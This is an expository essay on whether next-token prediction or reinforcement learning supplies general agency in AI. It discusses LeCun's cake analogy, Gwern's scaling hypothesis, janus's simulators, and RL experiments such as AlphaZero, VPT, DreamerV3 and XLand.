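According to Synced, people at DeepMind responded to the cake analogy by drawing a cake covered in cherries, to argue that RL can have many reward signals. Pieter Abbeel of the University of California, Berkeley, showed the picture at NIPS in 2017 and gave hindsight experience replay as an example of how to get more reward signals. In this method, the learner treats whatever happened as if it had been the goal. For instance, if a robot tries to push a puck to the left and sends it to the right, it can use the failed attempt as a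 successful example of pushing a puck to the right. This answers the objection that an RL learner gets almost no information from failures. But the extra information comes from observing where the puck went, so the method improves RL by letting it use the same kind of information as prediction.

In 2019 LeCun replaced "unsupervised" with "self-supervised" on the slide. The new term means learning in which the labels come from the data itself, as in pretraining on text. The argument stayed the same, and the slides of LeCun (2022) repeat the old bit counts under the new name. He told his 2019 audience that the next revolution would be neither supervised nor purely reinforced, and that it would use "massive amounts of data and very large networks". This was a good forecast, in outline, of how developers went on to build language models, and Lambert has since used the cake analogy to describe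 their training.

### LeCun's bet on video and planning

LeCun was not forecasting language models. His early slides include missing words in a long list of things to predict, but most of the examples are physical, such as a network that predicts how stacked blocks will fall. The aim is for machines to acquire common sense by watching the world. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun recalls that he had worked on video prediction for at least ten years, believing that a system able to do video could do everything. He had not expected self-supervised learning to succeed mainly in language.

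His explanation is that text has a finite vocabulary, so a network can give every possible next word a probability. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. The success of language models therefore supports his general claim that prediction can teach a great deal, but not his choice of what to predict.

He also did not expect prediction alone to produce an agent. The agent in the early slides has a world model, which predicts what each action would lead to, and an objective, which measures how bad each outcome would be. It simulates several courses of action and takes the one with the least bad predicted outcome. Part of the objective is fixed, like an instinct, and people train the rest to reflect what they value. In this design, the agent learns about the world through prediction, and its agency comes from using that knowledge to plan towards an objective.

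This puts LeCun closer to "Reward is enough" than the cake analogy suggests. Minimising long-term cost is equivalent to maximising reward, since cost is reward with the sign reversed, and his slides credit Sutton's 1991 Dyna system with the idea of trying things in your head before acting. He could accept the reward-is-enough hypothesis while objecting to the RL-agent conjecture.

LeCun set out the design more fully in his 2022 paper "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence". The architecture has six modules. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* explains that the machine learns its world model by self-supervision, then uses it to predict, reason and plan. It can act in two ways, which VentureBeat's *Yann LeCun's vision for creating autonomous machines* compares to Daniel Kahneman's fast and slow thinking. Mode 1 goes directly from perception to action,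 and Mode 2 plans with the world model. Wang's review, also titled *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, lists how machines can learn to represent, predict and act "largely by observation" as the paper's first challenge. The agent's basic aims come from a separate module called the Intrinsic Cost, so even if LeCun is right about how a machine should learn, better prediction will not determine what it tries to do. A critical post, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that nobody yet knows how to design this module so that the agent is controllable and kind.

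LeCun has grown more critical of language models. In the interview *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, he said they might be a component of a future intelligent system but were "missing essential pieces", and that RL would never be enough either. In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), he still complained of the "insane amounts of trials" that RL requires, and added that generative prediction works only for text and other discrete data. By April 2026 he was calling the idea that language models would reach human-level intelligence "complete BS" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

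His 2026 case against them, in the conversation with Manyika, has three parts:

- Predicting every detail of the input suits text but not the physical world, where most details are unpredictable.
- A pure language model has no world model with which to work out a plan for a new situation, so developers must train it for every situation it may meet.
- Developers correct it with answers from human experts, which becomes ridiculously expensive because there is no end to the questions people may ask.

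LeCun's remedy for the first problem is an architecture called JEPA, which learns an abstract description of its input that leaves out what cannot be predicted, and predicts in those terms. This is in effect his answer to the unreliable bits of 2016. He concedes that some newer systems search by generating many lines of reasoning and choosing the best, but says these are no longer pure language models. He also grants that a system can check its own programs and mathematical proofs, which is how reasoning RL works, though he thinks most other outputs need a human judge.

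At Brown, LeCun applied the argument to agents. He said that almost none of the current ones can predict the outcomes of their actions, which makes their way of choosing actions bad and possibly dangerous. This limitation does less damage to software agents than to robots. An agent that writes code can run it, read the error message and try again, so it often does not need to foresee the result. A car that drives off a cliff cannot try again. His objection applies most strongly to actions that are hard or impossible to undo, including some on a computer, such as deleting files. LeCun has a stake in the matter as executive chairman of AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to develop world models. He predicted in *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm*, a May 2026 episode of the Unsupervised Learning podcast, that the industry would recognise the change of approach by early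 2027.

### The bet on text

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay prompted by GPT-3, the writer Gwern Branwen made the fullest early case that predicting text could lead to general intelligence. Gwern borrows LeCun's cake image and remarks that "the cake layers are finally rising". The hypothesis is that simple networks become more intelligent as developers give them more parameters, data and computing power, without needing new principles.

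Gwern explains why prediction should lead to understanding by following a network through training. He measures its error in bits per character:

- A network that guesses at random needs 8 bits for each character.
- Learning how often each letter occurs brings this down to about 5.
- Learning which words exist brings it to 3 or 4.
- At about 2 bits, sentences begin to make sense.
- Between 1 and 2, a few sentences at a time sound human.
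- People doing the same task reach about 0.7.

He argues that the remaining gap between the network and a person is everything the network still fails to understand. It may write that ice cream put in a freezer will melt, or treat a dead character as alive. To remove the last errors, it would have to learn cause and effect, logic and how to infer what people are thinking.

These last improvements are tiny. In the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", a network that has learned nothing about gender has to guess between "he" and "she", which adds one bit to its loss. Averaged over the sentence's roughly 70 characters, that is less than 0.02 bits per character. Gwern concludes that the final bits are the most valuable, because they require most of what people call intelligence.

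LeCun infers the importance of each kind of learning from the number of bits it supplies. If Gwern is right, that inference is unreliable, because a few bits can matter more than all the rest, and the bits in a reward might be among them. Gwern's argument also implies that a network learns to reason slowly from text, since it can reduce its error for a long time by memorising facts. He had long thought the argument "logically impeccable" but unconvincing, because learning to reason might have required more text than exists. GPT-3 changed his mind, though he knew of nobody who had made quantitative predictions about when particular abilities would appear.

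Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, made the same case in 2023 with the example of a network that has read a detective novel up to the point where the detective is about to name the murderer. He argued that the network must work out who did it to predict the next word well. The example shows what perfect prediction would require, but a network can also do fairly well by guessing the least likely suspect.

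Sutskever also addressed the objection that a network trained on human text can only imitate people. He suggested that if asked what a person of great insight, wisdom and capability would do, the network might extrapolate to someone better than anyone in its data. Silver and colleagues had argued the opposite, that supervised learning might be limited to behaviour people already exhibit. Sutskever's prediction depends on the network extrapolating well in a direction where it has no examples, and the training objective does not measure whether it does.

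### Is a good predictor an agent?

In a later appendix to his essay, Gwern argues that a network trained on human writing learns to imitate agents, and that a sufficiently accurate imitation of an agent is an agent. The writing is full of people making plans and pursuing goals, so a capable network would almost certainly learn how to do the same. His main example is SayCan, a Google robot that could fetch a can of Coke on request, using a language model to choose the steps. SayCan is weaker evidence than it seems that prediction alone can produce agency, because the robot's physical skills and its estimates of whether each skill would work came from separate training on robot data.

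Gwern goes further and suggests that agency might appear even without human data. Treating a river as if it were trying to reach the lowest point lets people predict its course without calculating every current. Similarly, a network that had to predict thousands of different physical systems might do so most efficiently by learning one general method, which is to identify what a system seems to maximise and then work out how it would do so. That method is close to thinking like an agent. Gwern admits that nobody can say in advance how much data this would take, or how varied the data would have to be.

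In *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus (2022) distinguishes the predictor from the agents it imitates. The network is a simulator, like the laws of physics, and the characters in its text are simulacra, like the things that exist under those laws. The laws of physics govern how people move without sharing their goals, and a language model can likewise write a story in which two characters plot against each other without wanting either one to win. When the scene ends, a character disappears even if it was still pursuing a goal.

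Janus concludes from this that a predictor can simulate agents with any goals and any degree of competence, up to the limit of its own power. The post calls this the prediction orthogonality thesis. A better predictor does not necessarily produce better agents. For example, a model that continues the record of a chess game between beginners should play like a beginner, even if it could play much better. Janus expected prediction to produce agents, and in 2022 considered GPT the only way to get artificial agents that were capable outside toy settings. But these agents would be temporary and depend on the prompt. In janus's view, RL, by contrast, "creates agents", because the trained network and the agent tend to be the same thing.

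Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators*, which discusses the post, illustrates the difference with a person who has to predict the text of a manuscript in Oxford. The person might telephone the librarian and ask what it contains. According to the essay, GPT would not do this, even if it could explain how to make the call, and better predictions probably would not change that. The essay describes a simulator as more dangerous after human-feedback training, because it might settle into simulating one agent with goals of its own.

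Gwern and janus both expect a pretrained model to plan and pursue goals when the prompt calls for it, so a base model that completes a task after a suitable prompt would fit both views. They disagree about whether there is an agent behind the characters. For general agency, the more useful question is how reliably the model keeps to a goal. On this, janus predicts more clearly that, without further training, the model will pursue a goal only as long as the text makes doing so the likely continuation.

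### Forecasts of the combined route

Before OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, several people expected developers to combine the two kinds of learning. Brown and colleagues named RL as a promising addition in the 2020 GPT-3 paper. In an essay the same year, Gwern asked whether people would soon be discussing a far larger network, pretrained on text, video and robot data, as the "backbone" of an RL agent that learned and planned across thousands of tasks, including coding. The scheme would have seemed farfetched then, but in October 2025 he added the note "Roughly, yes." He also described OpenAI's strategy as running simple RL algorithms on top of large networks, so by his account the company most closely associated with text prediction was not relying on prediction alone.

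Two years later, Gwern was more definite in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, which discusses successors to Gato, a DeepMind network that learned to play games, control a robot arm and chat by predicting recorded behaviour. He wrote that RL agents might go "overnight" from the most frustrating area of the field to general-purpose products that people could adapt to their own tasks. He thought a larger Gato should be able to write code, fill in web forms and operate robots, and might even write the reward function for a new task from a description of it. Much of this describes the agents of 2025 and 2026 quite well, though they were not built as he expected, from a network pretrained on actions as well as words. By his later account, Google dropped the Gato line after ChatGPT appeared and concentrated on its language model Gemini.

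Sergey Levine, an RL researcher at Berkeley, held a third position, that prediction and reward each supply something the other lacks. In *Understanding the World Through Action*, Levine (2021) accepted that large networks need huge amounts of unlabelled data, but proposed using RL to learn from it. The network would learn a policy π(a | s, g), in which the action a depends on a goal g as well as the situation s, and it would practise reaching every outcome it could. To do this well, it would need to learn how actions affect the world over long periods. In terms of the cake, RL would make the sponge. Levine acknowledged that such methods were unstable, and that learning to reach any single state does not cover every task someone might set.

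Levine (2022) gave language models a larger role in *Offline RL and Large Language Models*, published in December 2022, days after the release of ChatGPT. He observed that a language model predicts which keys people will press on a keyboard. Its training does not reward success, so the right answer to a mathematics problem is more likely than a wrong one only because people typed wrong answers less often. But a model of what people do is valuable to an agent that has to deal with them. Levine therefore proposed that the language model should supply the understanding of people, and RL the "goal-directedness and intentionality". He did not think that ChatGPT's human-feedback training already did this, because it taught the model to give answers that people liked rather than to pursue a result through a long conversation. As evidence, he noted that ChatGPT almost never asked a clarifying question.

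His preferred method was offline RL on records of people doing the task. Suppose one technical-support worker is good at calming angry customers but gives wrong answers, and another solves hard problems but is less charming. Copying either would reproduce that worker's faults. An RL algorithm can estimate how much each step contributes to success, and so learn to calm the customer and then solve the problem, even if no worker in the records did both. This partly answers Silver and colleagues' doubts about fixed data, though it works only if the records include the necessary steps.

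Levine and his colleagues had tried this on a game in which an agent asks questions to find out which picture its partner has in mind. They trained the agent three times on the same conversations with different rewards. One version earned reward for finding the picture, another also lost reward for questions that got a yes or no answer, and the last lost reward for any question that got an uninformative reply. Since the replies came from the partner, the agent had to learn which questions would produce useful ones. Levine said such tasks were not "especially challenging" and that it was still unclear how much pretraining could reduce the experience RL needs.

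He was right about the division of labour that developers would try, but he expected a different kind of RL. He thought it would be impractical to have a model learn from fresh attempts for every application, and reasonable only for someone who wanted "to train one very general model once at great expense", which is roughly what the developers of reasoning models later did.

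## What it would mean for either view to be right

To call one kind of learning "enough" for general agency, or its "source", can mean at least three things:

- Enough in principle: with unlimited data, time and computing power, this kind of learning alone would produce general agency.
- Enough at feasible cost: it would do so alone with resources that somebody could actually assemble.
- The largest contributor: in the systems that people have built, it accounts for more of the ability than anything else does.

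The claim that reward is enough in principle is very weak, since even typing tokens at random and keeping whatever earned reward would satisfy it. The RL-agent conjecture is about what agents will do in practice, so it depends on whether the resources required are feasible. LeCun's cake analogy is about which kind of learning contributes most. Both views could be right. RL alone might produce general agency with resources that someone could obtain, while developers kept building agents that owed most of their abilities to prediction because that took fewer resources.

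Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) show in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* that a task prediction can learn in principle may take too many examples to learn in practice. They trained small language models to say whether a string of 50 bits contained an even or an odd number of ones. A quarter of the training examples worked through the string bit by bit, and the rest gave only the answer. After about 10 million examples, a model trained by prediction alone still did no better than chance. A short period of RL then raised its accuracy to 100%. On strings of 11 or 12 bits, prediction alone eventually succeeded. The network was big enough to represent the solution for 50 bits too, but prediction alone would have needed an unreasonable number of examples to find it. This is a toy task, known to be hard to learn without worked steps, so the result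 is little evidence of how often the same thing happens in real training.

### Six predictions and their tests

Much of the dispute is over the six predictions in the table. The first three come from "Reward is enough" and the last three from the pretraining-first side, though not everyone on that side accepts all three.

| Prediction | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
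|---|---|---|
| RL agents will in practice become generally intelligent | An agent that learns by trial and error in a rich environment gains many abilities that nobody rewarded directly | Agents with ever more experience and computing power stay narrow or stop improving |
| Prediction alone gives no principle for choosing actions | Base models get better at predicting but no better at keeping to a goal over many steps | A base model with nothing but a prompt reliably completes long and varied tasks |
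| Learning from fixed data cannot go far beyond what the data already solves | Models trained only on records level off near the best behaviour in them, while models that act go further | A model trained only on existing data solves hard problems that were still open when the data ended |
| Prediction must come first | RL fails without pretraining, and the same RL works better after more pretraining | An agent becomes generally capable with no pretraining |
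| Most abilities come from prediction | The base model can already do, at least occasionally, most of what the finished agent does | The finished agent reliably does many things that the base model does not manage in a large number of attempts |
| RL remains a small part of training | RL takes a small share of the computing power that goes into leading systems | Its share reaches or passes that of pretraining |

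The two views conflict most sharply over whether prediction must come first. A generally capable agent that learned by RL from scratch would confirm the conjecture and refute the claim that pretraining is necessary. An agent that started from a pretrained network would be less clear evidence for either conclusion, because Silver and colleagues allow for built-in knowledge.

Sutton has since taken a stricter line. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he rejected the idea that pretraining gives RL a useful starting point. He argued that prior knowledge is an initial belief about what is true, and that a language model has no goal that would make one thing the right thing to say. About a week later, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel pointed to AlphaGo, which learned from human games and still became superhuman. AlphaZero used no human games and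 was better, but Patel concluded that human data need not hold a learner back, even if it stops helping much at a large enough scale. He also claimed that nobody could have trained today's mathematics and coding models by RL from scratch, but offered no experiment to support this.

A failure of RL from scratch would be less conclusive than a success, since a defender of the conjecture could still blame the algorithm or the environment. Fixing the computing budget in advance, for instance at the amount used to train a leading language model, could help limit such excuses. Failure within that budget would then be evidence that reward is not enough with a feasible amount of computing power, at least for that algorithm, but it would not show that reward is not enough in principle.

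A test of whether prediction gives a principle for choosing actions has to account for the prompt, the surrounding software and the training text. A base model that books a train after reading a suitable prompt has taken its goal from the prompt, but an agent trained with RL does this too, so this alone shouldn't disqualify the base model. It is a bigger problem if the surrounding software tries several actions and keeps the one that worked, because then the software is selecting the action. The training text matters because a base model trained on transcripts of RL-trained agents has learned indirectly from reward.

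The difficulty in testing the prediction about fixed data is establishing what the data "already solves". It helps to use only data from before a cut-off date. Summarising the case for Sutton's position, Patel suggests that a language model trained on the data of 1900 could not have come up with relativity. That is a very demanding test, since nearly every physicist of 1900 would also have failed it, but the same method works with smaller discoveries and later dates.

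Whether a base model appears to have an ability can depend on the test. In the experiment with strings of bits, the pretrained model had learned to write out the steps a quarter of the time, which always led it to the right answer, and it guessed the rest of the time. When Tsilivis and colleagues sampled its answers at random according to its probabilities, its accuracy was therefore 62.5% (0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 50%). When they always took its most likely next token, it gave short answers without the steps and scored 50%. A tester who used only the second method would conclude that the model had learned nothing about the task. A test that allows unlimited attempts would instead credit a model with abilities it lacks, since even random typing would eventually pass.

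RL's share of computing power is the easiest of the six to measure, but LeCun's argument was about bits. Patel estimates that a language model rewarded only for its final result learns about one bit from an episode that may be tens of thousands of tokens long. RL could therefore use half the computing power and still supply a tiny fraction of the information. Also, not everyone who favours pretraining expects RL to stay small. In the interview, Patel told Sutton that people who want to build on language models would probably agree that most future computing power will go into learning from experience.

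### Is next-token prediction a kind of reward maximisation?

Patel also writes that "imitation learning is just short horizon RL", in which each episode is one token long. If he is right, anything learned in pretraining is also learned from reward, so no success of pretraining could count against "reward is enough".

The comparison is easy to work out. Suppose the network chooses a token at random according to its own probabilities, and earns a reward of 1 if it matches the token in the text and 0 if it does not. If the network gives the observed token a probability of p, its expected reward is p. The two gradients are:

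gradient of the expected reward = ∇p = p ∇ log p

gradient from prediction = ∇ log p

For a single token, the RL gradient points in the same direction as the prediction gradient but is multiplied by p, the probability the network gave that token. If the network gave "George" a probability of 0.5, RL would move the parameters half as far as prediction does, and at 0.01 only a hundredth as far. The network therefore learns very little through RL from the tokens it least expected, which are the ones it learns from fastest through prediction.

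Over many tokens, this factor also changes what the network learns to do. Suppose that in some context the next word is "he" 70% of the time and "she" 30%. Prediction trains the network to give them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. A reward for matching the next word trains it to write "he" every time, because that gets an average reward of 0.7. Choosing each word as often as it occurs would get 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58.

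One can remove the factor by changing the reward. *Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the prediction gradient is exactly what RL would give if the reward for the observed token were 1/p. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) derives the same result for supervised fine-tuning, then cancels the 1/p by multiplying each token's loss by its probability. Wu, Zhou and colleagues trained a small mathematics model this way on 100,000 worked solutions. Its average score on five mathematics benchmarks was 15.9 before training, 18.0 after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.6 with the change. So the factor can matter a lot in practice. But the model was still being trained to copy other people's solutions, and the paper describes the RL interpretation as only a "theoretical lens".

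The network earns the reward of 1/p with probability p, so its average reward is p × 1/p, which is 1 however well or badly it predicts. An agent that cared only about this reward would have no reason to improve. The gradients match because the calculation holds 1/p fixed during each update and then resets it. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) similarly warns that two objectives can share a gradient without being equal.

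A larger difference is that in pretraining the network's choices don't affect its next input. If it gives "George" a probability of 0.9 and the text continues with "Bill", the next token in its input is still "Bill". Because the text fixes every context in advance, the network gets no data on where its own choice would have led, and it cannot learn to choose a worse token now to reach a better position later. Sutton made this point in the Patel interview: "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them." In RL, as Silver and colleagues describe it, the agent's actions determine what it observes next.

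So a reasonable way to keep the hypothesis testable is to count training as RL only if the learner's actions change its later observations. Silver and colleagues don't count abilities that a designer rewards directly, but that restriction alone would not exclude pretraining. A reward for matching the next token directly rewards only prediction, and if Gwern is right, grammar, factual knowledge and reasoning all develop because they serve prediction, much as the squirrel's abilities serve its hunger. Under the proposed rule, ordinary pretraining is not RL. Reasoning RL narrowly qualifies because the model reads its own earlier tokens as it writes, and training an agent that uses tools clearly qualifies. A few methods fall in between, such as *RLP* (2025), which rewards a model during pretraining for thoughts that make the next token easier to predict.

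The pretraining-first view needs a similar restriction. Tsilivis and colleagues describe the RL of language models as next-token prediction on the model's own attempts, with each attempt weighted by its reward. That is a fair description of the update, but if it made RL a kind of prediction, the claim that most abilities come from prediction could not be proved wrong either. The claim should therefore cover only learning from existing text, not from the model's own attempts.

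### Dividing the credit

In the experiment with strings of bits, prediction alone failed, and RL that began too early in pretraining sometimes failed too. When two causes depend on each other like this, there may be no single answer to how much each contributed.

Suppose a test of general agency gives these scores out of 100, which are invented for illustration:

| | Without RL | With RL |
|---|---|---|
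| Without pretraining | 0 | 0 |
| With pretraining | 15 | 70 |

If pretraining comes first and RL second, the score rises from 0 to 15 and then to 70, so pretraining appears to contribute 15 points and RL 55. If the order is reversed, RL appears to contribute nothing and pretraining all 70. Comparing a base model with the finished agent always gives the first split, which favours RL, because pretraining is already in place. Asking what RL would have achieved without pretraining gives the second, which favours prediction. Each side can therefore choose the comparison that suits it, and their largest claims, 55 and 70, add up to 125 points when the total gain is only 70.

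The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing the proceeds of joint work, averages each cause's contribution over every possible order:

pretraining = (15 + 70) / 2 = 42.5

RL = (55 + 0) / 2 = 27.5

These do add up to 70. Pretraining gets the 15 points it produced alone plus half of the 55 that needed both, and RL gets the other half. But splitting the joint points equally is a convention, chosen because it treats the causes alike, and no experiment could show that it is correct.

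The shares also depend heavily on the test. If the base model scored 60 instead of 15 on easier tasks and the other scores stayed the same, pretraining's share would be 65 and RL's only 5. If it scored 0 on harder tasks, each share would be 35. Calling either one "the largest contributor" therefore means little without specifying the tasks and the rule for sharing credit.

Sutton put fluent use of language at "like 20 percent or a quarter of intelligence" in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast episode. He was dividing intelligence by ability rather than by kind of training, but the same problem arises if planning and using language well depend on each other. Sutton, who has co-founded a company to build agents that learn from experience, said in the same episode that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", though in practice they had been enemies.

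The four scores are more informative than the shares. The 15 is the score with prediction alone, and the 0 for RL without pretraining is the score with reward alone, given the resources used in that experiment. In this example neither is enough, even though pretraining has the larger Shapley value. Developers of language models can compare a base model with the finished agent fairly easily, but to get the score for reward alone, someone has to run RL on a network that has not been pretrained.

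## Reinforcement learning without pretraining

Researchers have often run RL on networks without pretraining, and the results depend heavily on how easily an untrained network can earn its first reward. Networks trained this way became the world's strongest Go and chess players. In Minecraft, a far more open game, they have found diamonds, but only with simplified controls. An untrained network that had to write whole answers in a human language would almost never earn any reward.

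### Board games

AlphaGo was first trained on human games, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019). Its successor AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, was given only the rules and started with random moves. It beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. AlphaZero then extended the method to chess and shogi.

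This is good evidence that prediction doesn't always have to come first. It is weaker evidence that training on human games limits a system's performance, because DeepMind also changed the network and the search method between the two versions.

Go is unusually easy to start learning by trial and error. When a program plays against a copy of itself, one side wins every game, so even a network with no skill wins half its games, which gives RL plenty of successes to reinforce. The opponent improves at the same rate, so the games never become much too hard or too easy. The rules are also simple enough for a computer to simulate millions of games exactly. Few other tasks have these advantages. For example, a program that presses keys at random will almost never book a train journey, so RL would have almost no successes to reinforce.

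### Minecraft after watching people play

Minecraft is closer to the rich environments that Silver and colleagues had in mind. Every game takes place in a new, randomly generated world of blocks, which players break, collect and turn into tools. Researchers often set agents the task of finding a diamond, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes. The player has to cut wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to mine stone for a better one, mine and smelt iron ore, make an iron pickaxe and dig deep underground.

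*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI pretrained a network on videos of people playing. Online videos show what happened in the game but not which keys the player pressed. OpenAI therefore paid people to play while it recorded their keys and mouse movements, and used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a network to infer the player's actions from video. This is easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the network can also look at later frames. The network identified 90.6% of keypresses correctly. OpenAI then used it to label about 70,000 hours of online video, and trained a second network to predict each action from the frames before it, just as pretraining on text trains a network to predict each word from the words before it.

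This network learned from prediction alone to chop down trees, swim, hunt animals and build a pillar under itself to climb. But it did not learn to pursue any one activity for long. It made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for OpenAI's paid players, and it never made any tools. Nobody could give it a task either, although early experiments with the videos' spoken commentary made it weakly steerable.

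Baker and colleagues then used RL to train for a diamond pickaxe, which takes three diamonds and two sticks. They gave a reward for each useful item on the way. A plank earned 1/20, a crafting table 1, an iron pickaxe 4, a diamond 8/3 and a diamond pickaxe 8. They compared several starting points:

- Random weights: the agent earned almost no reward. It sometimes got sticks by breaking leaves, but never learned to collect logs reliably.
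- The pretrained network: its reward rose to about 13. It learned to mine iron ore and make furnaces, but not to smelt the ore.
- The pretrained network after further training on videos of the early game: its reward reached 25. It made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players with the same goal managed these in 57%, 15% and 12%.
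- The same network, without a penalty for drifting away from its pretrained behaviour: it stopped improving after about 100,000 episodes, and obtained only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables.

The network failed to smelt iron even though its pretraining videos included players using furnaces. Baker and colleagues think it was too unlikely to smelt anything for RL to discover that smelting earned reward. Further training on early-game videos before RL made the network use its existing skills more often but added no new ones that they could see. Yet RL from that starting point got as far as diamonds. A modest change in what a network does before RL can therefore greatly change what RL achieves.

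The penalty mattered for a related reason. Without it, the network probably lost later skills that had not yet earned any reward while RL was strengthening the first few, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In this experiment, much of the value of pretraining lay in behaviour that the agent didn't use until long after RL had begun.

Baker and colleagues use a calculation to explain why RL from random weights failed. Cutting a log with the normal controls takes 60 consecutive attack actions. An agent that attacks half the time at random has a chance of 1 in 2⁶⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁸, of doing this, even if it is already facing a tree. The whole RL run lasted 16.8 billion frames. If every frame were a fresh attempt in front of a tree, such an agent would cut a log about once in 70 million runs. A learning agent can do better, because other rewards may teach it to attack more often, but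 OpenAI's agent did not do much better. Each of these results comes from a single training run, but the differences are probably too large to be due to chance.

### Minecraft without human data

In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) present DreamerV3, which found diamonds without any human play to learn from. A version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in 2025. DreamerV3 has three networks, which learn together while the agent plays:

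- The world model compresses each image into a short code and learns to predict the next code and the next reward from the agent's action. It also learns to reconstruct the image from the code, so that the code retains what the image contained.
- The actor chooses actions. It learns by practising on sequences that the world model predicts, about 15 steps long.
- The critic estimates how much reward will follow after those steps.

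All ten agents that Hafner and colleagues trained on Minecraft found at least one diamond, which contradicts the claim that learning such a long task requires human data. But the two systems played under different conditions.

| | VPT | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human play in training | About 70,000 hours of video | None |
| Controls | Mouse and keyboard, including dragging items in menus | Simplified actions, with one-step crafting and no need to hold a key down for long |
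| What the agent observes | The image on the screen | A smaller image, plus its inventory, health and hunger as numbers |
| Reward | A different amount for each useful item, up to 8 for a diamond pickaxe | 1 for each of 12 milestones, and 0.01 gained or lost for each heart of health |
| Length of an episode | 10 minutes | Up to 30 minutes |
| Experience during RL | 16.8 billion frames | 100 million steps |
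| Computing | 720 GPUs for 9 days to pretrain the largest version, then 80 GPUs for 6 days of RL on a smaller one | 1 GPU for 9 days |
| Diamonds | In almost 20% of episodes | In 0.4% of episodes at the end of training |

DreamerV3 needed far less compute and experience than VPT, but VPT was about 50 times more reliable, despite harder controls and shorter episodes. Because the two systems differ in so many ways, we can't infer from this comparison how much pretraining helps.

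Hafner and colleagues' tests of other algorithms help to explain why RL from random weights failed at OpenAI. With the simplified controls, a standard algorithm called PPO earned an average of 5.1 of the 12 points available for the 12 milestones. OpenAI had used a close relative of PPO, which earned almost nothing with the normal controls. The controls therefore probably account for much of the failure. The failure is still relevant to general agency, because an agent that works for people has to operate software designed for people.

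DreamerV3 also received more help than "from scratch" suggests. It was rewarded for 12 milestones, from a log to a diamond, including every pickaxe on the way, so the agent learned from the reward which items to make. Tool-making in Minecraft is therefore a poor test of the reward-is-enough hypothesis. Finding caves, avoiding lava and remembering a route would be better tests, because the agent received no reward for them.

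Learning to predict was important even without pretraining. On 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues blocked the world model's codes from learning from reward in one test and from reconstructing the input in another. Performance depended mostly on the reconstruction. This fits LeCun's claim that most of what a machine learns comes from predicting its input. But the agent had no earlier, separate stage of prediction. It learned to predict from its own play, as "Reward is enough" allows, while it was learning to earn reward.

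DreamerV3 outperformed specialised algorithms on more than 150 tasks, including Atari games and simulated robots, with the same settings for every task. The algorithm is general, but it produces specialised agents. Each benchmark score comes from an agent trained for that benchmark, and Hafner and colleagues leave a single world model for many domains to future work. The algorithm also still performs poorly when rewards are hard to find, scoring 0 on the Atari game Pitfall, where a human player scores 6,464.

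Its successor, Dreamer 4, learns from human play first, although the same researchers had already shown that an agent could do without human data. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that Dreamer 4's world model trains on 2,500 hours of recorded Minecraft from OpenAI's data. The policy starts by copying the players and then improves through RL inside the world model, without playing the real game. The survey compares this to how developers build language models. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that Dreamer 4 was the first agent to get diamonds purely from recorded experience, and that it did much better than a version of VPT trained without RL in the game, even though Dreamer 4 used 100 times less data.

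### DeepMind's attempt at a general agent

Two months after "Reward is enough", DeepMind published a more direct test of whether RL produces broadly capable agents. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) reports that agents learned by RL, without human demonstrations, in XLand, a simulated 3D environment that automatically generates new worlds and multiplayer games. DeepMind trained the agents in generations, each of which began by learning from the best agent of the previous one. It judged them by the distribution of their scores across many games, so that an agent could not make up for failing completely at some games by excelling at others.

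The agents showed broad ability on games that DeepMind had kept out of training, and failed completely only on a few that people could not do either. Of all these experiments, this one came closest to the RL-agent conjecture, because a single agent handled many goals, including some it had never practised.

However, all the new games came from the same generator as the training games, and the paper claims general ability only within XLand. It says the results "hint at" the possibility of training such agents more widely. XLand's design also made learning easier. The paper describes the environment's range of tasks as smooth, which roughly means that similar tasks call for similar behaviour, so an agent that can play an easy game has a good chance of some success at a slightly harder one. People had to build this gradual path from easy to hard, and it is not obvious how to build one that leads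 to writing software or practising law.

### Why language is harder

Suppose a network has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the correct answer to a question is 20 tokens long. With random weights, the network in effect picks every token at random. The chance that all 20 are right is:

(1 / 50,000)²⁰ ≈ 1 / 10⁹⁴

Usually more than one answer would be acceptable, but this makes little difference. Even if a billion billion answers were acceptable, the network would succeed only once in 10⁷⁶ attempts. With a million times more computing power, a success would still take as long as 10⁷⁰ attempts at the original speed.

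Now suppose that pretraining has produced a network that gets the answer right 1% of the time. If a developer samples 64 answers, the chance that at least one is correct is:

1 − 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.47

RL then has a success to reinforce on nearly half of such questions. If the network were right only once in 10,000 attempts, RL would have a success to reinforce on about 0.6% of them. For RL to work, pretraining has to make success likely enough to occur within a feasible number of attempts, but it doesn't have to make the model good at the task.

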